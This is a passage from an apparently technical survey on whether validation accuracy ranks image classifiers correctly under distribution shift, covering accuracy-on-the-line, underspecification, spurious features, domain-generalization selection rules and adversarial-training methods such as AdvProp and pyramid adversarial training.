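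Rank transfer is how far the order of models on validation data matches their order on the hidden test. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For K models without ties it is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. It is +1 for the distant test and −1 for the close one. A value near zero means that validation is no better than drawing lots.

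Rank correlation treats a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top, but a developer submits only one model. A few very weak candidates can also raise the correlation, because they come last on both the validation set and the hidden test. The shortfall, which is the gap on the hidden test between the chosen model and the best candidate, is therefore worth checking too.

### Accuracy on the line

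Models often keep their order under other distribution shifts, as they did on ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models with different architectures, settings, training times and amounts of data. They tested each model on images from the same source as its training data and on images from a shifted source, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

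They first put both accuracies through the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near the ends, where percentages bunch together. On this scale the models often lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)) + b$$

Because Φ⁻¹ always rises with accuracy, models exactly on a line with positive slope keep the same ranking under shift, however much their accuracy drops. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. FMoW and iWildCam come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts.

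| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animals in camera traps | new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
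| iWildCam | new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Longer training, more training images and different regularisation moved a model along the line but not off it. A developer who tunes only these things and faces this kind of shift can trust validation to separate good settings from bad ones. Validation is less helpful for choosing between two candidates half a point apart, even when R² is high over a wide range of accuracies.

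Pretraining on other data can put a model on a different line relating validation accuracy to test accuracy. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed a different line from models trained from scratch, though on FMoW both groups shared one line. If the candidates lie on two lines, choosing by validation accuracy may pick the wrong model overall, even if it ranks the models within each group correctly. For example, CLIP was far more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet-trained networks that had better validation accuracy.

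The relation also depends on the type of shift. With Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. On ImageNet-A, which consists of images that one network misclassified, the relation is nonlinear.

### Why would accuracies fall on a line?

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra offer one explanation, based on their observation that a more accurate model seldom fails on a picture that a less accurate one gets right. If the better model gets right every picture that the worse one does, no change in the mix of pictures can put the worse model ahead. The order can reverse only if the worse model gets some pictures right that the better one misses, and the shift favours those pictures.

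Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model that produces the line itself. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let an image be the vector yμ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, and its probit accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift change μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change σ to γσ. Substituting these gives

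$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. This cosine is typically about 1/√d for a random direction in d dimensions, or 0.003 for an image with 150,528 values. The second term is therefore nearly zero, which leaves a line of slope α/γ.

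This argument assumes that the shift's direction is unrelated to the classifiers. An adversary who knows the weights can choose Δ to make the second term large, and the relation can then be far from linear. Pretraining data that contain information about Δ can put a model above the line.

For the trend to hold, the shift must also change the noise's covariance only by a constant factor. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When they replaced uniform Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The theoretical model simplifies real photographs to two Gaussian distributions, but it correctly predicted which kind of noise would break the trend.

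### Models that tie on validation

A linear trend between validation accuracy and accuracy on shifted images can't help choose among models with the same validation accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave quite differently on shifted images.

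They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, whose pretraining had used about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation across copies, with the ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity:

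| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |

The copies differed only slightly in accuracy on ImageNet validation images, about as much as chance would produce if they were all equally good. For ResNet-50, the spread was 24 times as large on pixelated images. If that spread is roughly normal, the best of 50 copies would score about five points above the average. Validation accuracy did not help identify that copy, since none of its correlations with accuracy on the corrupted images was distinguishable from zero.

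The natural shift was milder. On ObjectNet, the best of 50 ResNets would be only about half a point more accurate than average. Validation accuracy slightly predicted ObjectNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, though only the BiT figure was clearly above zero. Despite their similar accuracy, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

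These results are compatible with the straight lines because Miller and colleagues compared models with very different accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seeds. Validation can help choose a 76% model over a 60% one and still be useless for choosing among fifty models that all score 76%.

The same problem appeared in medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

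### Camelyon17-WILDS

The spread can be much larger when hospitals differ. Camelyon17-WILDS contains small images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether an image contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth the validation set, and a fifth the test set. Stains and imaging procedures vary between hospitals, so the same kind of tissue can look different.

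Miller and colleagues validated their models on new images from the training hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on those images ranged from about 50% (chance on this task) to 95% at the test hospital. A developer who saw only validation accuracy could not have told these models apart.

The variation remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each type of model, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the variation a lot but did not remove it.

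Part of the cause may be that images from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so thousands of them carry only as much information as far fewer independent images. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by building test sets from many altered copies of a few pictures. Accuracy on the shifted images became more variable, and the increase was much larger than when they built the training set this way.

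Validating on the fourth hospital is one remedy for a hidden test of this kind, because its data are also shifted from the training data. But the fifth hospital's stain may differ in another way, so a model that copes with the fourth hospital's stain may not cope with the fifth's.

### When the order reverses

The worst case so far has been a tie, but validation can also systematically favour the wrong model if the training data contain a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. Suppose one classifier recognises cows by shape and is right 90% of the time everywhere. Another relies on grass in the background, which gives the right answer for 95% of the validation pictures but only 60% of the hidden test pictures. Validation picks the second classifier, however many validation pictures there are.

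In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, more passes brought slightly higher accuracy on images from the training hospitals and lower accuracy on images from the test hospital.

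The changes in validation accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24 versions of the last layer at once, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These versions covered a wider range and made the pattern much clearer. As validation accuracy rose, accuracy at the test hospital first rose and then fell.

They also showed how an earlier study could have missed the falling trends. When they kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the plot showed a vertical band of models with similar validation accuracy instead. Discarding models with less than the highest validation accuracy creates the same problem, because the discarded models might have done better under shift.

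Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between validation and shifted accuracy, to different extents, in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, which pairs photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. On Waterbirds, stopping training when validation accuracy peaked meant missing the peak in shifted accuracy.

The paper does not estimate how common such reversals are. In Camelyon17, the clearest examples are last layers deliberately made different from one another, which is not how most developers produce candidate models. The effect of training time is closer to ordinary practice, since developers often use validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

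Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can also reverse the order of models under shift. In one experiment they coloured handwritten digits so that colour was a spurious feature, mislabelled some of them, and trained networks until they had memorised every label. Validation and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, shifted accuracy fell as validation accuracy rose.

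They repeated the experiment on satellite images, with the region of the world as the spurious feature, and trained more than 400 models. With a label noise rate of 0.5, models that had memorised the training set showed an inverse correlation. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks had prevented complete memorisation.

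Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a linear model. To fit a wrong label, the model has to give weight to features that are irrelevant to the task. These weights may do little harm on validation images, but their effects add up when a shift moves many of the irrelevant features in a harmful direction. In their simulations, when some labels were wrong, more training data raised validation accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. However, a noise rate of 0.5 is far above the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set.

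### Do the usual benchmarks contain harmful spurious features?

On most benchmarks, models with higher validation accuracy also score higher on the shifted test set, even though spurious features can reverse that order. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to the choice of benchmarks, not to spurious features rarely doing much harm in practice. A test set reveals that a model relies on grass to recognize cows only if enough of the cows in it stand somewhere else. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reliably exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under these conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks do show one, so they conclude that these benchmarks don't test what researchers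 use them to test.

The argument undermines the line as evidence that spurious features are harmless. A developer can still use the line, but needs to know whether the hidden test resembles these benchmarks. If the hidden test is another ImageNetV2, validation works well, even if the benchmark is a poor test of the harm from spurious features.

A test set can also contain both kinds of picture. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between several hundred and several thousand models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one got right. An optimisation procedure then searched for a subset of the images on which models with higher validation accuracy did worse. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

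| Dataset | Shifted images | Images in the subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, animals at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches instead of other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

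A search for negative correlations tends to find some by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the final correlations on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept their strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had only a weak positive correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations.

The images in each subset also had some visible features in common. In Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all the images and −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest typically showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. Validation still ranks models well when the hidden test has the same mix of images as the full dataset, but it may rank the wrong ones highest when the test consists mainly of night-time pictures.

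### How the selection rule changes the winner

With training images from several sources, there is more than one way to validate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways using DomainBed, their testbed for domain generalization, the task of learning from several sources (domains) and then classifying images from a new one. In PACS, for instance, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then face sketches. The three rules for choosing a model were:

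- Training-domain validation: keep back some images from every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on all of them together.
- Leave-one-domain-out: train with one training domain missing, test on that domain, repeat for each domain, and choose the settings with the best average.
- Test-domain validation: choose by accuracy on images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't accept it as a valid benchmark method, because a developer would not have those images.

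They ran nine training algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random choices of settings each time and three repetitions of the whole study, which came to 45,900 networks. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training on the pooled images. CORAL and MMD push a network's internal features to have similar distributions in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Average accuracy on the unseen domains was:

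| Algorithm and data | Training-domain (%) | Leave-one-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL, all seven | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD, all seven | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM, all seven | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| ERM, Colored MNIST only | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, Colored MNIST only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

CORAL ranked first under the training-domain rule, and MMD ranked first under the other two. IRM rose from eighth of nine to second under the oracle rule, mostly because of its gain on Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits with colour as a spurious feature. IRM had its 11.7-point lead over ordinary training on that dataset only under the oracle rule. The search had produced good IRM models, but validation on the training domains could not identify them.

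Choosing without the oracle lowered accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. For ordinary training on Terra Incognita, accuracy was 47.2% under the training-domain rule and 52.7% under the oracle, though both rules chose from the same 20 models in each search. On VLCS and DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in several styles, the difference was only 0.4 points.

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but many had left their selection method unclear. Yu (2024) notes in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that some researchers may have used test data to choose their settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization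 in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested eight algorithms on chest X-rays from four sites and also found no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Every such rule assumes something about how the hidden test relates to the available data. Training-domain validation assumes that the new domain is similar to the old ones, while leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that it differs from them about as much as they differ from each other. A developer can't check either assumption without images from the new domain.

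### Rank transfer in a 2026 study

Most of these studies plot or correlate accuracies without showing how the model a developer would choose performs under shift. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured rank transfer directly. In each repetition, they trained 48 networks with different settings and compared their ranking on validation data with their ranking on shifted data. They used molecular and biological data and small fully connected networks, so the numbers do not carry over to image classifiers.

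For two properties of drug-like molecules, rank correlations were between 0.44 and 0.77. In one of these tasks, the researchers deliberately created a mismatch between validation and test molecules, and the correlation was still 0.72. The correlation was 0.19 for the response of cancer cells to drugs missing from the training data, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks. Selection failed when the shift changed which models were better. A shift alone was not enough, since the task with the deliberate mismatch had one too.

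The protein task with the negative correlation shows how that can happen. The training and validation proteins all had low values of the property being predicted, and every test protein had a higher value than any of them. Validation favoured networks that did well within the low range, but the test required extrapolation beyond it. The best network on the test proteins was typically four times as wide as the one validation chose, with about twice the learning rate and less regularisation. The chosen network's mean squared error on the test proteins was 22.92, compared with 20.58 for the best of the 48.

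Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped to fix such failures with a second score, computed from the strength of a trained network's internal activations on training examples. On most tasks, the score correlated with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's test loss and its training loss. But adding it to the validation ranking made the choice of model significantly worse on the protein task where validation was weakest.

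A smaller gap does not guarantee a better model, because test loss is training loss plus the gap. A network with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has a test loss of 0.5, which is better than the 0.6 of a network with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1.

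## Do adversarially robust classifiers do better on natural shifts?

Validation accuracy already predicts accuracy under many natural shifts. Adversarial accuracy is a useful second score for a developer only if it adds to that prediction, which means that when two models have the same validation accuracy, the more adversarially robust one should do better on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues ran the broadest test of this idea, evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, for about a billion predictions in total.

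### The 204-model comparison

The collection had three main groups. There were 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and 86 models with some robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture. Another 30 had trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. (These counts, from the paper itself, add up to 194.)

The natural shifts were also of three kinds:

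- Dataset shifts consist of pictures gathered in another way. They include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
- Consistency shifts add the neighbouring frames from the same videos.
- The one adversarially filtered shift is ImageNet-A.

For synthetic shifts, Taori and colleagues used 38 types of corruption, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and four PGD attacks of 100 steps each. The attacks take a lot of computation, so for these they tested most models on only a tenth of the images.

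The researchers then took the models outside the standard group and checked whether those with more synthetic robustness were also further above the trend on ImageNetV2, that is, had more effective robustness. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 for the accuracy drop under PGD. They repeated the analysis for the other shifts, this time measuring effective robustness on both the synthetic and the natural side:

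| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

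Effective robustness leaves out whatever standard accuracy already predicts, so these correlations nearly answer the developer's question. For ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, adversarial robustness added almost no predictive information beyond standard accuracy.

One reason for the weak correlation on ImageNetV2 is that nearly all the models were within about two points of the trend. Even a perfect second score could have gained a developer only a point or two. The attacks were also mild, with ℓ∞ budgets of at most 2/255.

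Two pairs of models in the collection come close to the case of a tie on validation. Each pair consists of the same EfficientNet with and without a method called AdvProp, which adds adversarial images to the training data:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average under PGD (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 79.8 | 30.9 | +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B2 with AdvProp | 79.7 | 46.3 | −0.25 |
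| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.1 | 31.8 | +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B3 with AdvProp | 81.1 | 51.1 | +0.29 |

A developer who used adversarial accuracy to break both ties would have chosen AdvProp each time, losing about 0.4 points on ImageNetV2 in one case and gaining about 0.1 in the other. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Full adversarial training lowers standard accuracy much more. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the collection scored 76.1% on ImageNet, and a version trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 scored 47.9%. Average accuracy under PGD rose from 21.2% to 47.0%. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only about two points, from −0.8 to +1.4, far too little to offset the 28-point loss in standard accuracy.

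Some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than the averages did. For example, effective robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness was 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 trend, about the same as its baseline.

The most consistent gains came from more training data, and they were small too. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which used 300 million additional images from Google's JFT, was 1.1 points above, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT was 0.2 points below the trend. All these models predate CLIP, whose advantage on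 sketches is far larger.

### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarially trained models do stand out on the consistency shifts. For these shifts, the standard score is accuracy on one frame from each clip, the anchor frame. The shifted score counts the model's worst answer across the anchor frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judged similar to it.

On average, the adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their predictions changed less between frames than expected from their anchor-frame accuracy.

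Relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the worst frames from the ordinarily trained version of the same model, was negative. For the ResNet-50 variants it averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, although their effective robustness was 4.3 and 3.9 points. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 therefore does better on the worst frames than expected from its standard accuracy, but still worse than an ordinarily trained one. Among models trained on more data, only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness, at 2.4 and 7.4 points.

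An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between video robustness and robustness to synthetic changes in brightness, hue and saturation. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, and they point out that the earlier analysis did not fully control for standard accuracy. A more accurate model tends to do better on both recoloured pictures and neighbouring video frames, which produces a correlation even if neither kind of robustness contributes to the other. The two studies also prepared their videos differently.

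For example, one model in the collection was trained on images with altered saturation. It lost only 1 point under such changes, while an ordinary model lost 12. On the videos, however, it lost 18 points, nearly as many as the 19 the ordinary model lost.

### Paintings, toys and sketches

Renditions are the main exception among the dataset shifts. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, which put it far above the trend, and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, which means it was more accurate than the same network without adversarial training. Several adversarially robust models also had positive effective and relative robustness on ImageNet-Sketch.

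The network with the 22.7 points also had extra layers that filter noise out of its internal features, so adversarial training may not explain the whole result. Across the whole collection, robustness to PGD correlated only weakly (0.30) with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Models trained on more data reached up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, though their training images may have included renditions.

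Among models trained without extra data, an AdvProp model was the most accurate on ImageNet-R, at 57.8%. Its effective robustness was only 7.5 points, but its base network had much higher standard accuracy.

### AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses adversarial images to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They first reproduced the usual drop in accuracy from adversarial training. EfficientNet-B3 had 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training, and 78.2% after training only on images perturbed by up to 4/255.

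They suspected that the network was struggling to combine two distributions. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's internal values by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither kind well. AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers, main and auxiliary:

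1. Attack the network on a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean batch through the main normalisation layers and the perturbed batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights. All the other layers are shared.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary normalisation layers.

In symbols, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

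with the first loss computed through the main layers and the second through the auxiliary ones. These are the results for EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the main comparison. The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error, for which lower is better:

| Training of EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 84.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 |
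| Clean and adversarial, shared normalisation | 85.1 | 40.4 | 56.0 |
| AdvProp | 85.2 | 44.7 | 52.9 |

For this network, separate normalisation made little difference on ImageNet but added 4.3 points on ImageNet-A. It made more difference to the ImageNet accuracy of four ResNets. Training them on adversarial images with shared normalisation lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation, raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

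Most of AdvProp's 7.0-point gain on ImageNet-A may come from better standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. At that rate, AdvProp's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet would account for at least 5.6 of those 7.0 points. On EfficientNet-B3, AdvProp added only 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on ImageNet-A.

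The best attack strength for training depends on the size of the network. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest, reached 77.6% on ImageNet when trained with perturbations of at most 1/255, but only 77.1% at 4/255. EfficientNet-B7 did slightly better with the stronger attack. Earlier studies that found only harm from training on adversarial images had used perturbations of up to 16/255 and weaker networks. Xie and colleagues think both choices made the distributions of clean and adversarial images harder to reconcile.

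AdvProp also takes much more compute to train. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aims to keep the benefits with less compute. Shortening AdvProp to 15 passes through the data severely reduced its performance.

### Pyramid adversarial training

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not apply to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022), instead changed the attack. When an attacker can change every pixel freely, a large budget may destroy the object in the picture. A change in brightness can be just as large and leave the object recognisable. They therefore allowed large changes to whole squares and only small changes to single pixels:

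$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{clip}\left(x+\sum_{s} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}(\delta_s)\right)$$

Here δₛ is a perturbation that is constant within squares s pixels wide, and mₛ is its multiplier. With ε = 6/255, the attack can change a colour channel by up to 120/255 across a 32-pixel square (multiplier 20), 60/255 across a 16-pixel square (multiplier 10) and 6/255 at a single pixel (multiplier 1).

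The network trains on clean and perturbed images together. Two details turned out to matter:

- The attack pushes the image towards a randomly chosen label. When it pushed away from the correct label instead, the network learned to recognise the attack itself and did better on perturbed images than on clean ones.
- Training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Earlier methods left it off for the adversarial images. Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same parts for a clean image and its perturbed copy, which they call matched dropout.

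They trained the same vision transformer on ImageNet in several ways. All the scores are percentages:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9 | 67.5 | 29.3 | 17.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.1 | 67.8 | 29.4 | 19.2 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| Pixel attack | 80.4 | 68.8 | 30.1 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
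| Pyramid attack | 81.7 | 70.8 | 32.9 | 23.0 | 47.7 | 36.8 |
| Pyramid attack, unmatched dropout | 79.4 | 67.4 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 52.3 | 40.3 |

Random noise with the same pyramid structure gave only a small part of the gain from adversarial training, so computing the perturbations against the model helped. Training with the pyramid attack raised accuracy on all six test sets. Better standard accuracy explains part of this improvement. The linear fit by Recht and colleagues predicts that a gain of 1.8 points on ImageNet brings about 2.0 points on ImageNetV2, where the actual gain was 3.3. The gains on renditions and sketches were much larger, at 9.4 and 7.7 points.

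Unmatched dropout gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, but it gave the best scores on renditions and sketches. The pixel attack had a similar effect on another architecture, MLP-Mixer, lowering accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet, 0.9 on ImageNetV2 and 1.2 on ObjectNet, and raising it by 5.9 on ImageNet-R. The best way to use adversarial images therefore depends on whether the hidden test contains photographs or drawings.

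The benefits also remained with more training data. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, training with the pyramid attack still added 0.9 points on ImageNet, 2.7 on ObjectNet and 4.9 on ImageNet-R.

Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so the method slows training considerably. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reduces this computation by learning one perturbation for all images. In one comparison, this shortened training from 36.5 to 26.6 hours and raised the gain in ImageNet accuracy from 0.6 to 2.0 points. With a different augmentation, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

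These results support adding adversarial images to the training data more strongly than they support choosing models by adversarial accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues did not aim for adversarial robustness, and they ranked training methods by accuracy on clean and naturally shifted images.

### Does adversarial accuracy survive a shift?

Researchers normally measure adversarial accuracy by attacking images that resemble the training data. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead attacked shifted images, to test whether a model that resists perturbations on familiar images also resists them on shifted ones. They evaluated 706 adversarially robust models on 23 dataset shifts, 8 natural and 15 corruptions. The summary scores give the natural shifts and the corruptions equal weight.

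| Training data and attack | Budget | Average fall in adversarial accuracy (points) | Predicted ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 18 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 71 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 27 | 43 |

Adversarial accuracy tends to fall more under distribution shift for models that start out more robust. On CIFAR-10, the leading ℓ∞ model fell 26 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, while a much weaker one fell 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%.

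Even so, under many shifts, adversarial accuracy on familiar images predicted adversarial accuracy on shifted images well, and the models fell close to a straight line. Li and colleagues calculated the ceilings in the table by extending those lines to a hypothetical model with perfect adversarial accuracy on familiar images. This method assumes that the lines stay straight far beyond the best existing models. For fog on ImageNet, the slope was only about 0.1, so ten more points of adversarial accuracy on clear images brought about one more point in fog.

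One severe exception was HAT, a training method that lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It ranked 22nd on familiar images but 57th when the ranking also covered shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

A developer whose hidden test contains unperturbed images needs to know instead whether adversarial accuracy on images from the training distribution predicts ordinary accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. This agrees with the 204-model study, although Li and colleagues tested only adversarially robust models.

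Adversarial training made ordinary validation accuracy a better predictor of accuracy under some synthetic shifts. For Gaussian and shot noise on CIFAR-10, a linear fit between accuracy on clean and noisy images had an R² near 0 for ordinarily trained models and about 0.8 for adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise lowers the accuracy of ordinary models by very different amounts, and that adversarial training reduces both the drop and its variation between models. Clean validation accuracy may therefore rank candidates better for a noisy hidden test if all of them were adversarially trained.

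Resistance to one kind of attack also does not reliably predict resistance to some others. Among the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, adversarial accuracy at the usual budget explained 98% of the variation in accuracy at a larger ℓ∞ budget, but only 10% under an attack that bends the image slightly.

### Other benchmarks and newer work

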